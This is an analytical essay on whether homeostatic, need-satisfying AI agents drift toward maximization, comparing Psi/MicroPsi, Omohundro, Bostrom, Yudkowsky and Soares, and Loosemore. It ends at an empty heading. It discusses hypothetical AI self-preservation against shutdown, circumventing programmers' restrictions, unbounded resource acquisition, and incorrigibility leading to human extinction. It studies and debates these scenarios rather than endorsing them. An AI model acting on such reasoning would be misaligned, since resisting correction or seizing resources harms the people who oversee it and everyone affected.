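# Whether homeostatic, need-satisfying agents drift toward maximization

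## What a homeostatic agent is and what drift toward maximization would mean

A homeostatic agent acts to keep one or more quantities near particular values, and does worse when it has too much of them as well as too little. Designers of artificial agents borrowed the idea from the study of the body, which keeps its temperature, blood sugar and salt within narrow limits. Such an agent works to satisfy its needs and stops once they are met. The question is whether a very capable agent would still stop. It might, or it might gather resources without limit, spend everything it could get on protecting itself against future shortages, or rebuild itself as a maximizer, an agent for which more of something is always better.

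A warehouse robot might need to keep its battery near 80 per cent charge, because an empty battery stops it and an overfull one wears out, and its motor near 40 degrees Celsius. When the charge falls to 60 per cent, the robot drives to its dock, and it unplugs at 80. When the motor gets too hot, the robot slows down. When both readings are in range, it stands still. But if the mains supply sometimes fails, a charge of 80 per cent today does not guarantee 80 per cent next winter. A robot that can plan years ahead, and can buy and build things, might therefore keep acting to secure its future charge even when both readings are in range.

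### Set points, regulated variables and drives

The basic terms come from physiology. *A physiologist's view of homeostasis* (Modell, Cliff and colleagues, 2015) lists five parts that a homeostatic mechanism must have: a sensor that measures some variable, called the regulated variable; a mechanism that establishes its normal range; an error detector that compares the two; a controller that turns the error into commands; and effectors, such as sweat glands or muscles, that change the variable. The set point is the value, or often the range of values, at which the need counts as met. For human blood glucose, the range is 70 to 110 milligrams per decilitre. A fever raises the set point for body temperature, and the body's clock shifts it over the day.

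Modell and colleagues also separate regulated variables from variables that the body changes only to regulate something else. The heart speeds up and slows down to hold blood pressure steady, but heart rate has no set point of its own because the body has no direct sensor for it. This distinction matters for an agent that plans. The charge in the robot's battery is a regulated variable, while a shed full of spare batteries is an external store, a resource outside the regulated variable that protects it later. The number of spare batteries has no set point unless a designer provides one.

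The strength of the push to act is the drive, and it grows with the distance between a regulated variable and its set point. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give it a formula. If h is the current level of each regulated variable and s its set point, the drive is

D = (Σ |sᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where the sum runs over all the regulated variables, and n and m control how steeply the drive climbs. The reward for any outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive.

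With n = 4, m = 2 and a single variable, the drive is the square of the gap. A robot whose charge is 20 points below its set point therefore has a drive of 400. Gaining ten points lowers the drive to 100, a reward of 300. The next ten points bring a reward of only 100, and ten more overshoot the set point, for a reward of −100. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, a paper on salt appetite that uses the same formula, likewise states that taking in more has a negative reward for an animal already at its set point. A second unmet need can reduce the reward for meeting the first. If the robot's motor is also 10 degrees too hot, closing a ten-point gap in charge brings a reward of about 41 instead of 100, because most of the drive remains.

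Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent rewarded for closing gaps has no reason to open them deliberately, the way a person might skip lunch to enjoy dinner, provided that the agent discounts the future, meaning that it gives later rewards less weight. The behaviour that earns such an agent the most reward also keeps the discounted sum of deviations lowest. Suppose each step's delay cuts a reward by a tenth, and the robot deliberately lets its charge slip ten points and restores it one step later. It loses 100 in reward and gets back 90. Without discounting, the loss and the gain would cancel out, and the agent would have no reason to hurry back to its set point.

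A homeostatic agent can also act before a deficit occurs. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a warning cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature fell markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent whose only reward was the reduction of drive learned to do the same. Acting to prevent a future shortage is therefore ordinary homeostatic behaviour, but it is an open question how far an agent with much longer foresight would take it.

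### Psi theory and MicroPsi

A robot with two readings is a simple case. The main designs for agents with many needs are the Psi theory of Dietrich Dörner, a psychologist at the University of Bamberg, and MicroPsi, a software architecture that the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach has developed from Dörner's theory since 2003.

Dörner, Schaub and Detje, in *Das Leben von Ψ* ("The Life of Psi"), describe their agent as a small steam engine on wheels, alone on a simulated island of 45 places. It burns oil from sunflowers and hazelnuts and drinks from puddles, and falling rocks damage it in some places. It cannot stay beside the sunflowers, because it also runs out of water.

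Each need works like a leaking tank. The engine uses up oil and water, so the levels sink, and a mark on each tank shows where the level should be. Dörner and colleagues define a need as the signal that a variable has departed from its set value. MicroPsi calls this signal an urge. In the original theory the signal accumulates, growing with both the size and the duration of the shortfall. The programmers take the logarithm of the total, so the pressure rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

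Bach, in *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, gives each need a target value and measures the urge as the distance between the target and the current value. Four further settings complete the description:

- a weight, for the need's importance relative to the others
- a gain, for how much satisfaction a good event brings
- a loss, for how much a bad event hurts
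- a decay, for how fast the tank leaks when nothing happens at all.

Because of the decay, the agent can never satisfy a need once and for all.

Several urges are usually active at once, but only one can control the agent's behavior. An urge becomes a motive when memory connects it with a goal, a situation in which the agent could satisfy it. In Dörner and colleagues' model, a selector multiplies the strength of each need by the expected chance of success, and the motive with the largest product takes control. If thirst is at 0.8 and the agent has a 30 per cent chance of finding water, the product is 0.24. If hunger is at 0.5 and the chance of finding food is 90 per cent, the product is 0.45, so the engine goes for the sunflowers even though its thirst is stronger. Bach (2016), in *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture*, also lists opportunity as a factor, along with an adjustable selection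 threshold that keeps the agent from switching back and forth between two motives of similar strength.

In MicroPsi, a move toward the target value produces a pleasure signal and a move away from it produces displeasure. The agent learns from these signals, which link the urge to the situations that relieved or worsened it. Pleasure depends on the change in the level, so a level that stays at its target produces none. The proof about skipping lunch assumes that a gain produces as much pleasure as a loss of the same size produces displeasure, but MicroPsi sets the two separately for each need. If a designer sets the pleasure well above the displeasure, the agent can gain net pleasure after all by moving away from the target in order to return to it.

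The needs fall into three groups. The physiological needs include food or fuel, water, and physical integrity, which means avoiding pain and injury. Bach does not include survival, which he treats as an abstract concept. An agent that meets its physiological needs will tend to survive without aiming to. The social needs are affiliation, which is replenished by signals of acceptance such as a smile, and internal legitimacy, which is conformity to norms the agent has made its own. The cognitive needs are competence, certainty (also called uncertainty reduction), and aesthetics, which is a need for order and better representations of the world, or for particular sights and stimuli.

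Psi theory treats competence and certainty as needs with their own tanks, whereas most discussions of AI treat them only as means to other ends. The certainty tank fills whenever an expectation comes true, even an unpleasant one, as when a man is soaked by a thunderstorm he predicted. Surprises drain it, as does not knowing how to reach a goal, and a low level sets off exploration. The competence tank fills each time the agent satisfies any other need, and also when it has any visible effect on its surroundings. Dörner and colleagues give the example of wrecking a telephone box. They state that these two needs ultimately increase the agent's control over its environment.

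So a design made entirely of bounded needs can include a need for control. This need has a set point, and an agent with enough competence and certainty has no urge to learn or master anything more. But both decline over time. For example, Psi's memory fades, so places it has not visited for a long time become unfamiliar again and it goes back to exploring. Bach models a neurotic personality by raising the decay and loss of competence and certainty, which produces an agent that must replenish both very often and reacts badly when it fails. A bounded need that never stays satisfied can keep an agent busy indefinitely without making it insatiable.

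The tank picture also leaves unclear whether a surplus creates an urge. In Bach's formula the urge is the absolute distance from the target, so a surplus counts as much as a shortfall. In Dörner's tanks, a need arises only when the level falls below the mark. The same ambiguity appears in a recent descendant of these designs. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, describe a dialogue agent that regulates needs such as competence, affiliation and nurturing toward "acceptable target bands". They reject an agent that would "maximize nurturing forever". Yet their formula for an urge applies a weighted curve, for instance an S-shaped one, to the gap between target and level. An S-shaped curve responds strongly to a shortage and hardly at all to a surplus, so a penalty for too much nurturing would have to come from some other part of the design.

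### Four agents and three options

Whether an agent counts excess as a loss determines what it does when offered more than it needs. Suppose an agent must choose one of three options and take in everything it receives. Option P gives 100 units for certain. Option Q gives either 90 or 130 units, with equal probability. Option R gives 400 units for certain. Four kinds of agent, which all care about the number x of units they get, choose as follows.

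| Agent | Rule | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity maximizer | highest expected x | 100 | 110 | 400 | R |
| Capped maximizer | highest expected value of min(x, 100) | 100 | 95 | 100 | P or R |
| Satisficer | any option with expected x of at least 100 | 100 | 110 | 400 | P, Q or R |
| Set-point agent | highest expected value of −(x − 100)² | 0 | −500 | −90,000 | P |

The capped maximizer's utility rises up to 100 units and stays flat beyond that. It counts the 130 in option Q as 100, which averages with the 90 to give 95. The extra 300 units in option R neither raise nor lower its utility, so it is indifferent between R and option P. But if P had a one per cent chance of delivering 99 units instead of 100, P's expected utility would fall to 99.99 and the capped maximizer would take R. The set-point agent would still take P, because its score for P would drop only from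 0 to −0.01, compared with −90,000 for R.

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option whose expected result reaches a threshold. This rule doesn't rank the acceptable options, so some other part of the agent, or chance, has to pick among P, Q and R. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gives the example of a satisficer that assigns each paperclip a utility of one and has a target of nine. Being 90 per cent sure of having made ten meets that target. Some people also use the word, confusingly, for an agent whose utility has an upper limit. Armstrong points out that such an agent is a maximizer with a bounded utility function, so it belongs in the second row of the table.

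The set-point agent is also a maximizer in the decision-theoretic sense, because it assigns every option a number and picks the option with the highest. But it doesn't want as many units as possible, since its best outcome is exactly 100 units and every unit beyond that does harm. Much of the argument about homeostatic agents could be avoided by distinguishing between maximizing in the decision-theoretic sense and wanting as much of something as possible.

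The example is limited by its assumption that the agent must take in everything it receives. A robot offered 400 units of charge can usually put 80 in its battery and the rest in the shed, and the penalty for excess applies only to the battery. Once storage is possible, even the set-point agent may have a reason to accept option R, depending on what it expects to need later and on the drawbacks of keeping a store.

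### Three meanings of drift

People who say that a homeostatic agent would drift toward maximization have at least three different things in mind.

Quantity maximization means seeking as much of some quantity as possible, with no level that is enough. A robot that filled one warehouse after another with batteries, and valued each new battery as much as the last, would be doing this. The set-point agent in the table does not maximize its regulated variable, and more intelligence would only make it better at reaching 100. Anyone who predicts drift toward quantity maximization has to explain how the penalty for excess disappears, or why it never applied to what the agent accumulates.

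Assurance maximization is seeking ever greater certainty or precision that a bounded goal is and will stay met. Armstrong's example is an agent with a bounded utility function that makes no more paperclips than it needs but obsessively counts the ones it has. Our robot might add a second charge sensor in case the first is faulty, then a generator, then a guard for the generator. Suppose the chance of a power failure is 8 per cent and each backup halves it. The chance falls to 4 per cent, then 2, then 1, but never reaches zero, so another backup is always worth something, even though the battery never goes above 80 per cent. From outside, this could look just like quantity maximization, with the same sheds full of batteries. But the hundredth backup is worth so little to the robot that a trivial expense or a slight conflict with another need would stop it from adding one, whereas a quantity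 maximizer values the hundredth battery as much as the first.

The agent might also gain an open-ended goal, one that more resources would always help it pursue. For example, the robot might start with its two set points and end up trying to learn everything about power grids. This could happen through the robot rewriting its own program, through learning, or through competition that favours robots with broader goals. Calculations like those in the table cannot rule this out, because they assume the agent's utility function stays fixed.

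Most of the disagreements depend on which of these is meant. One can argue against quantity maximization on the grounds that a thermostat gains nothing by heating a room past its set point, and still argue that a clever thermostat would maximize assurance by securing a spare boiler. Both arguments can be right, and neither addresses whether the thermostat might acquire an open-ended goal.

### How the dispute arose

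The dispute took place between about 2000 and 2013, much of it on mailing lists, among people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines with a range of abilities like that of humans. It began as a disagreement over whether a real AGI would run on an explicit utility function. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had proposed a hierarchy of goals with Friendliness toward humans at the top. Goertzel (2002), in *Novamente goal system*, answered that his own AGI design had no built-in hierarchy, though suitable settings could approximate one, and he doubted that a top goal would keep its meaning while the system modified itself. Yudkowsky (2005), in *The athymhormic AI*, dismissed the separate human systems for eating and for thinking as a "grab-bag of ad-hoc mechanisms" left by natural selection, and held that any decently designed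 AI would use one mechanism for both. In the same year Loosemore (2005), in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, argued that an AGI would need a motivational system underneath its intelligence, although he expected an AI that understood its own motives to be able to switch them on and off. When he proposed testing small systems of this kind in virtual worlds, Wilson (2005), in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, replied that designing an AI's motives by trial and error would probably get everyone killed. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, then made a general argument for the utility-function side, that self-improving systems of any design will tend to represent their goals as economic utility functions unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. Loosemore still maintained in 2011, in *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, that an AGI could have motives as stable as a human being's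 without the modules for selfishness and aggression. Pei Wang, in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), rejected the premise that an AGI's goals would stay fixed, because the goals it acts on can come to differ from the ones its designers put in.

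## The case that bounded needs do not restrain a capable agent

In the same 2008 paper, Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions, and that they would protect themselves, acquire resources and use those resources efficiently. He called these tendencies drives, and described them as present "unless explicitly counteracted". Unlike a homeostatic drive in the physiological sense, which fades as the battery approaches 80 per cent, Omohundro's drives are conclusions about which actions are useful, and they last as long as those actions stay useful.

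Omohundro's standard example is a robot that plays chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation of the paper, he points out that the robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it will try to stay on. He also expects simple restraints to fail. If programmers lock the system out of its own code, it will treat the lock as another problem to solve. If they give it a revulsion against changing itself, it may build other agents to run the changed program. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later statement of the argument, adds that the robot would have a reason to rob banks, because money would buy it chess books and tutors.

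The robot in that later version has a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible, so the example can't show what an agent with a bounded goal would do. Omohundro also leaves room for exceptions, writing that "most goals" require resources and that more resources "usually" allow better outcomes. A robot that cared only about winning ten games would have a reason to stay switched on until the tenth win. It takes a further argument to show that the robot would carry on afterwards, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied one.

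### Goals with a limit

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He notes that people have no drive to file a tax return, though filing one serves almost everyone's goals.

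Bostrom then considers agents with limited goals, including one that cares only about a small region of space, such as its home planet. It could still use resources from the rest of the universe to build computers that work out better ways of using the resources inside the region, and to build ever stronger defences around it. Each addition would help less than the one before, but Bostrom expects the effort required to fall too. Once an agent can build a probe that copies itself, it can colonize much of the observable universe with only the effort of designing and launching one, so even a small benefit would be worth pursuing.

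Another of his agents has the final goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. It can then run a second batch of tests in case the first was faulty. Each further batch brings much less benefit than the last, but the benefit never reaches zero, so the agent keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests.

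In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom applied the same reasoning to targets with a minimum or a range (quoted by the legal scholar John Danaher in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies). A sensible agent that updates its beliefs on evidence never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, because its perception is fallible. So an agent told to make at least a million paperclips should keep making them in case it has miscounted. A set point blocks this response because if the goal is exactly 32 paperclips, a spare one spoils the result, just as extra charge harms the robot's battery. But the agent can still recount, so a penalty for excess shifts the extra effort from making paperclips to checking them, without removing the uncertainty that motivates it.

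An obvious repair is to let the agent stop once it is 95 per cent sure of success. Danaher also reports Bostrom's answer to this, which is that nothing guarantees the agent would reach 95 per cent by a method that a human would find natural. This answer is weaker than the point about certainty, since it shows only that an extravagant method is permitted, and an agent with a threshold has no reason to prefer one. Danaher was undecided. He complained that Bostrom was entertaining so many far-fetched possibilities, but conceded that they might become probable with a sufficiently advanced AI.

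Bostrom attaches a condition to the paperclip case that retellings tend to omit. The agent *could* pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so", and it keeps testing only while no other action has a higher expected utility. An agent with one goal and nothing else to do easily meets this condition. Our warehouse robot also needs to keep its motor cool, so a thousandth battery inspection might not be worthwhile if it warmed the motor even slightly.

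Discounting can prevent an expansion from starting, but it does not set a date at which a worthwhile expansion ends. The homeostatic agents that Keramati and Gutkin studied give later rewards less weight, but Bostrom argues that discounting shrinks the future drawbacks of expansion along with its future benefits. Suppose that each step of delay cuts the value of a benefit by a tenth, and that a probe uses one unit of resources and brings back protection worth four units ten steps later. At launch that protection is worth about 1.4 units, so the agent launches the probe, and it will find the next one equally worthwhile whenever the time comes. If the probe brought back only two units' worth, that would be worth about 0.7 at launch, and the agent would never send one. Bostrom allows for this possibility when he lists a very high discount rate among the reasons a superintelligence without rivals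 might leave a technology undeveloped.

### One need that never satiates

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* gives the fullest statement of the view that bounded needs offer no protection, and answers its title question "Probably not." It is a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

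Yudkowsky and Soares grant that some preferences satiate. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but on land the same person doesn't keep a growing stockpile of oxygen canisters. Other preferences are harder to fill. Most people would take an easy opportunity to become much richer or greatly improve the world, and would take the next one as well. A person with both kinds of preference is insatiable overall. The same would hold for an AI with many needs if all but one were satiable.

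The arithmetic is easy to check. Let x be the robot's charge, scaled so that 1 is the set point, and let y be the number of facts it has learned about power grids, an interest with no upper limit. Its utility is

U = min(x, 1) + εy

where ε is a very small positive number, say one millionth. Suppose the robot has 1,000 units of resources, each of which can raise either x or y by one. The first unit goes to the battery, where it adds 1 to utility instead of a millionth. After that, more charge adds nothing. A millionth is more than nothing, so the other 999 units all go to learning about power grids. They produce less than a thousandth of the robot's total utility and take 99.9 per cent of its resources. If ε were a thousand times smaller, the robot would divide its resources in exactly the same way.

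Making the battery a true set point, with a penalty for overcharging, barely changes the robot's behavior. If the robot scores its charge as −(x − 1)², it stops charging half a millionth short of the set point, because beyond that another fact is worth more than a little more charge. It still spends everything else on y, because the penalty applies only to the battery.

The size of ε does affect what the robot will risk. With 999 units to gain, it would reject any plan with more than about a one in a thousand chance of losing all its charge. But the formula puts no ceiling on εy. With a billion units to spend, the facts would be worth about 1,000 and the full battery still only 1, so the robot would give up the battery if it could keep learning without one. A minor interest, harmless in a weak agent, can outweigh every bounded need in a powerful one. That would not happen if the value of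 facts kept rising but levelled off below some maximum. The robot would still spend all its spare resources on them, but would never risk much charge to do so.

The result depends on two assumptions. The agent must have at least one open-ended need, and it must have no need that penalizes accumulation. To see how much the second assumption matters, suppose that every unit the robot gathers disturbs its other needs by some small amount δ:

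U = min(x, 1) + εy − δ(x + y)

If the penalty δ is two millionths, each unit spent on y gains one millionth and loses two millionths, so the robot stops when its battery is full. The claim therefore holds "however small the weight" only if the penalty is smaller still, and the argument from insatiability doesn't establish that it is.

The natural reply is Bostrom's point that better technology makes resources easier to acquire. If δ stands for fuel, effort or wear on the motor, technology will reduce it while ε stays the same, and eventually ε will be larger. This reply works for what it takes to acquire things, but not for a need that accumulation itself frustrates, such as a set point for the number of batteries the robot owns. Making batteries easier to get doesn't make a surplus more desirable. Bostrom allows for this, since another of his reasons for leaving a technology undeveloped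 is a final value that requires abstaining from it. Omohundro's qualifier "unless explicitly counteracted" would also cover it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the first assumption, that an agent will have an open-ended need, is likely to hold because an AI's goals will be messy. The more complicated the goals are, the more likely it is that at least one is difficult or impossible to satisfy. If an agent has 20 needs, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is 88 per cent. But the needs of a designed agent aren't independent. In MicroPsi every need has a target and the programmers use the same formula for every urge, so the needs are likely to be all bounded or all faulty together. The estimate is more plausible for the kind of AI Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, which acquires its preferences through training rather than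 from a formula someone wrote. They hold that nobody knows how to reliably give such an AI any chosen goal.

The formula also assumes that needs add up without affecting one another. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a hope that rests on similar reasoning, that an AI might pick up a slight preference for free people getting what they want and spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it, which would still be a great deal. They think this hope is an illusion, partly because an AI's other preferences would distort any small one: "They're not all independent." A critic could reply that if needs interact, a need for rest or order might distort an open-ended curiosity into something milder, and the combination of a satiable and an insatiable preference need not be insatiable. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that almost any distorted version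 of an open-ended curiosity would still use up resources, whereas only a narrow range of preferences about people would be good for people.

### Certainty, defence and the red car

An agent with only bounded needs might still always want more resources. Yudkowsky and Soares give two ways this could happen. In the first, a general form of Bostrom's paperclip argument, the agent is never certain it has accomplished its goal, so it would rather spend the universe's resources on raising its confidence by tiny increments. In the second, the agent is sure it has succeeded but wants its success to last. If it wants to protect even one thing until the end of time, it could use any amount of matter to build defences against aliens who might arrive millions of years from now.

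One example is a superintelligence that cares only about painting a particular car red. The job takes an afternoon, but the AI could then spend extra energy making sure the car really was red and build defences around it so nobody could ever paint it blue.

Both arguments predict assurance maximization, and the argument from defence applies more directly to homeostatic agents than to Bostrom's paperclip maker. Once that agent has made its thirty-two paperclips, it keeps working only because it cannot be certain that it made them. A battery has to be recharged repeatedly, so a homeostatic need always concerns the future. How much the agent would do to secure that future depends on how far ahead it looks. A robot that cared only about the coming year's charge would have no use for defences against visitors in a million years. *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on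 Bostrom's book, lists short time horizons, risk aversion and goals that take few resources to fulfil as features that would make large investments in infrastructure less attractive.

The car example is also unusually favourable to the argument, because an AI that cares about nothing else gives up nothing by building another wall. The diver is a better guide to agents with several needs, but Yudkowsky and Soares's analogy is then evidence against their conclusion. People need air all their lives and can't be certain of having it next year, but they don't fill their houses with canisters, because the risk is small and they have other uses for the money and space. Predicting that an AI would behave differently requires assuming either that it runs out of other uses for its resources or that it has so many resources that even the least valuable precaution is worth taking. How large a reserve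 such an agent would want is a question for decision theory, and the answer depends on the risks it faces and what it would have to give up to build the reserve.

### Satisfied agents that need a great deal

Even if these arguments fail and an AI can be fully satisfied, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the result to be grim for humans, because the AI may still be hard to satisfy. Even an AI content with a single galaxy would leave nothing for the people who live there. It might also regard humans as competitors for the galaxy, or as a source of threats, since people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival.

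Even an AI that regarded humans as neither competitors nor threats might kill them as a side effect of its work. It would start on Earth, and the most straightforward way to reach other solar systems would be to use up the Earth's resources first, leaving the planet uninhabitable. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the way humans treat chimpanzees. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, though hardly anybody wants to exterminate them and many people work to protect them, because humans want the land and wood where they live. The plentiful space elsewhere doesn't protect the chimpanzees, because humans can use that space and still take the chimpanzees' land.

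The danger here comes from where the set point is and from indifference to everything else. It involves no drift toward maximization, since an AI whose goals never changed could cause it. It also shows that a bounded need can be large. A need that is both bounded and small ought to be safer. Shulman (2010) proposed in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that if nobody can build reliably safe AIs, systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy might still reduce the risk. A robot that needs one battery at 80 per cent has little reason to seek resources on a planetary scale. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that assurance and defence can make even this need require many resources, so their case depends on those arguments whenever the set point is modest.

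### Pushing in a direction and pushing a little

Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case mainly on a claim about which structures of mind are simple and stable. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* they call the argument from the sum of preferences a simplification of this claim, which is harder to convey. They think "Push on reality in the following direction" is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than an instruction to push a little and then stop. The restrained version needs several clauses. The agent must push only so far, must not build anything else that pushes harder, and must not "go too hard on pushing exactly the right amount". The second clause is needed because a lazy agent might find it easy to get its work done by building harder-working helpers. The third rules out assurance maximization, which a set point alone doesn't do.

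Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the claim with people who say they have no great ambitions. They ask whether such a person would really decline to wipe out malaria if offered a friendly genie who grants wishes and explains every side effect in advance. They conclude that much of what looks like contentment in people is reluctance to make an effort, and that greater intelligence and wealth let an agent achieve far more with the same effort. But a homeostatic agent is supposed to stop because more would be worse for it, even if getting more took no effort. The genie example shows that a lazy agent may want more than its behaviour suggests, but it gives little evidence about an agent that wants no more.

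Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a large international project, free of the commercial pressure that leads companies to prefer tireless AIs, that trains a system on problems that penalize it for doing too much or persisting too long. They expect the training to produce "something like a surface patch". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step to improve its score in training, would make the system act with restraint in situations like the practice problems. They think gradient descent would be unlikely to find a deep restraint that would survive while developers pushed the system until it could cure cancer and while the system reflected on and modified itself.

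Yudkowsky and Soares cite the experience of people who have tried to solve this problem. They report a recurring lesson "in all of the research on this problem to date" but do not list the studies. The companion page *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"* gives more detail on the related problem of corrigibility, which means an AI letting its programmers correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed corrigibility as a research goal in 2014, and researchers at their institute and elsewhere found that simple definitions of it ran into difficulties even in toy models. The two attribute these difficulties to how problem-solving works. In their account, a capable system succeeds by finding strategies that nobody anticipated and by going around obstacles, including its programmers' restrictions. They therefore call corrigibility "anti-natural" and expect an attempt to combine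 it with great capability to break one or the other.

This evidence concerns corrigibility, which is a different property from homeostasis. A corrigible agent has to defer to people whose wishes may conflict with its goal, so its skill at reaching the goal works against the restriction. A set point is part of the goal itself, so when the robot stops charging at 80 per cent, it isn't being kept from anything it wants. The analogy with corrigibility is closer when people impose a limit from outside, for instance by forbidding an agent to own more than two spare batteries when a third would help it meet its other needs.

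The claim about simplicity is also hard to assess because Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a measure of simplicity. Written as a formula, −(x − 1)² is about as short as x. They could fairly answer that a short formula doesn't imply restraint, because an agent that maximizes −(x − 1)² still pushes toward ever greater exactness. But then their claim, applied to a homeostatic agent, supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw for AI in general. It gives a reason to expect a capable agent to pursue its set point relentlessly, but no reason to expect the penalty for excess to disappear.

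The failures of toy models show that the definitions tried so far are inadequate, but a better one may exist. The prediction about surface patches is hard to test because Yudkowsky and Soares expect trained restraint to fail in systems far more capable than the ones it was trained in. A present-day agent that reliably stopped when its needs were met would therefore be at most weak evidence against their view, while one that kept going after such training would support it.

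## The case that homeostatic drives are stable

The agents in Omohundro's and Bostrom's examples all work toward an explicit goal. Loosemore (2014) argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that this design causes the alarming behaviour, and that an AGI built differently would not show it.

He calls the design "Canonical Logical AI". It represents both its knowledge and its goals as statements, each with a degree of truth. A planner breaks each goal into subgoals, a utility function assigns a number to every state of the world, and the system tries to maximize that number's expected value. If the programmers get the goal statement wrong, the mistake shapes everything the system does. His alternative, "swarm relaxation", has no goal statement to get wrong, and any utilities it calculates are not central to its behavior.

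### Many weak constraints

Loosemore had already described the mechanism in his 2011 mailing-list message. In his account, the thinking part of the mind is made of many simple units, each adjusting its state to fit its neighbours, like molecules in a soup joining into larger ones. Outside factors fix the state of some units. The state of those connected to the eye, for instance, depends on the light that reaches the retina. Other units attach to these fixed ones and form larger structures, which make up the contents of working memory. The motivation system is another source of fixed units. Its many scattered units push the thinking part toward wanting certain things, and toward getting them in ways that fit the rest of the system.

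The constraints between units are weak enough that the others can override any one of them. Suppose our warehouse robot works this way and considers filling the building with batteries. A hundred constraints bear on the plan, including the need for floor space, the risk of fire and the staff's objections. Ninety count against it and ten in favour. If a fault reverses one of the ninety, the count becomes 89 to 11 and the robot still rejects the plan. If the robot's only goal were to store as much charge as possible, nothing would count against the plan. The constraints also act on one another, so the reversed one now conflicts with most of its neighbours, which tend to restore it. Loosemore describes the system as always settling toward a "large global attractor", a state that it returns to after a disturbance.

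He draws three conclusions about an AGI that starts out with empathy for humans. It can develop new ideas only if they are consistent with that empathy. If it can redesign itself, it will keep its motives consistent with the original ones. And random damage, such as a cosmic ray striking the motivation module, is very unlikely to leave it with a working set of violent motives. He compares this to a cosmic ray giving a person a fully functional third arm.

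The argument works only if the constraints fail independently. Suppose each of the hundred has a one in ten chance of being wrong about the battery plan. If the errors are independent, the chance that more than half are wrong is less than one in a billion billion. But if the robot learned them all from the same misleading experience, they could all be wrong together, and the chance might be close to one in ten. Loosemore calls the constraints "mutually-reinforcing". That helps when one of them is wrong, but it would also preserve a shared error, because the wrong constraints would outweigh any that was right.

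A stable motive can also be unbounded. Loosemore hopes for an AGI that is an "altruistic saint", and such a saint might have no obvious point at which it would consider its help to humanity enough. His argument is therefore mainly a reply to the prediction that an agent will acquire an open-ended goal it did not start with. Applied to a homeostatic agent, the argument suggests that the penalty for excess would survive, since removing it would conflict with much else in the system. It also suggests some protection against assurance maximization, because building the hundredth backup generator would conflict with many small considerations, provided that the designers put them in or the agent learns them.

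### An agent that knows it can be wrong

The nanny in Loosemore's title is an AI that is programmed to maximize human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip, whether they like it or not. He thinks such a machine would have to believe it was infallible, because it would dismiss its programmers' warning that the plan was obviously the result of a design error. Yet a superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts are vague, that its probabilities can be mistaken and that it often cuts its searches short for lack of time. According to Loosemore, no coherent system could know all this and still treat its conclusions as beyond question. He predicts that a logical AGI would notice the contradiction and redesign itself as a swarm relaxation system.

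In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, Loosemore adds that a machine that ignored overwhelming evidence about the drip would probably have ignored evidence throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

A reader of the longer version replied that the machine need not be making an error. Suppose programmers want benevolence and write code that maximizes a quantity, B001, which they believe is the same thing. The AI may work out that they would have preferred B002, and so understand them perfectly, but still maximize B001 because that is what its code does. Loosemore answered that the reader was only repeating the standard argument that the paper had refuted. Another reader wondered whether a drive to seek the truth might lead the AI to care about real benevolence. Such a drive might well lead the AI to find out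 what benevolence is, but it wouldn't necessarily make the AI want to be benevolent. The first reader's objection seems right for a machine with a single goal statement. It has less force against swarm relaxation, where the programmers' protests could help determine what the system wants.

An agent that knows it is fallible isn't necessarily more moderate. Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps checking its 32 paperclips because it knows it could have miscounted, and it would stop sooner if it believed itself infallible. An agent can respond to doubt by abandoning an extreme plan or by gathering more evidence, depending on what else it cares about.

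Loosemore also rejects the assumption that an AI must put efficiency first. Programmers could make efficiency one goal among many and rank it low. But Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on efficiency being a goal. A robot with limited fuel and several needs can meet more of them if it wastes less, so it has a reason to be efficient even if nobody programmed it to be. That reason weakens once its needs are met and likely to stay met, because saving more fuel then does the robot hardly any good.

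### What keeps the constraints in place

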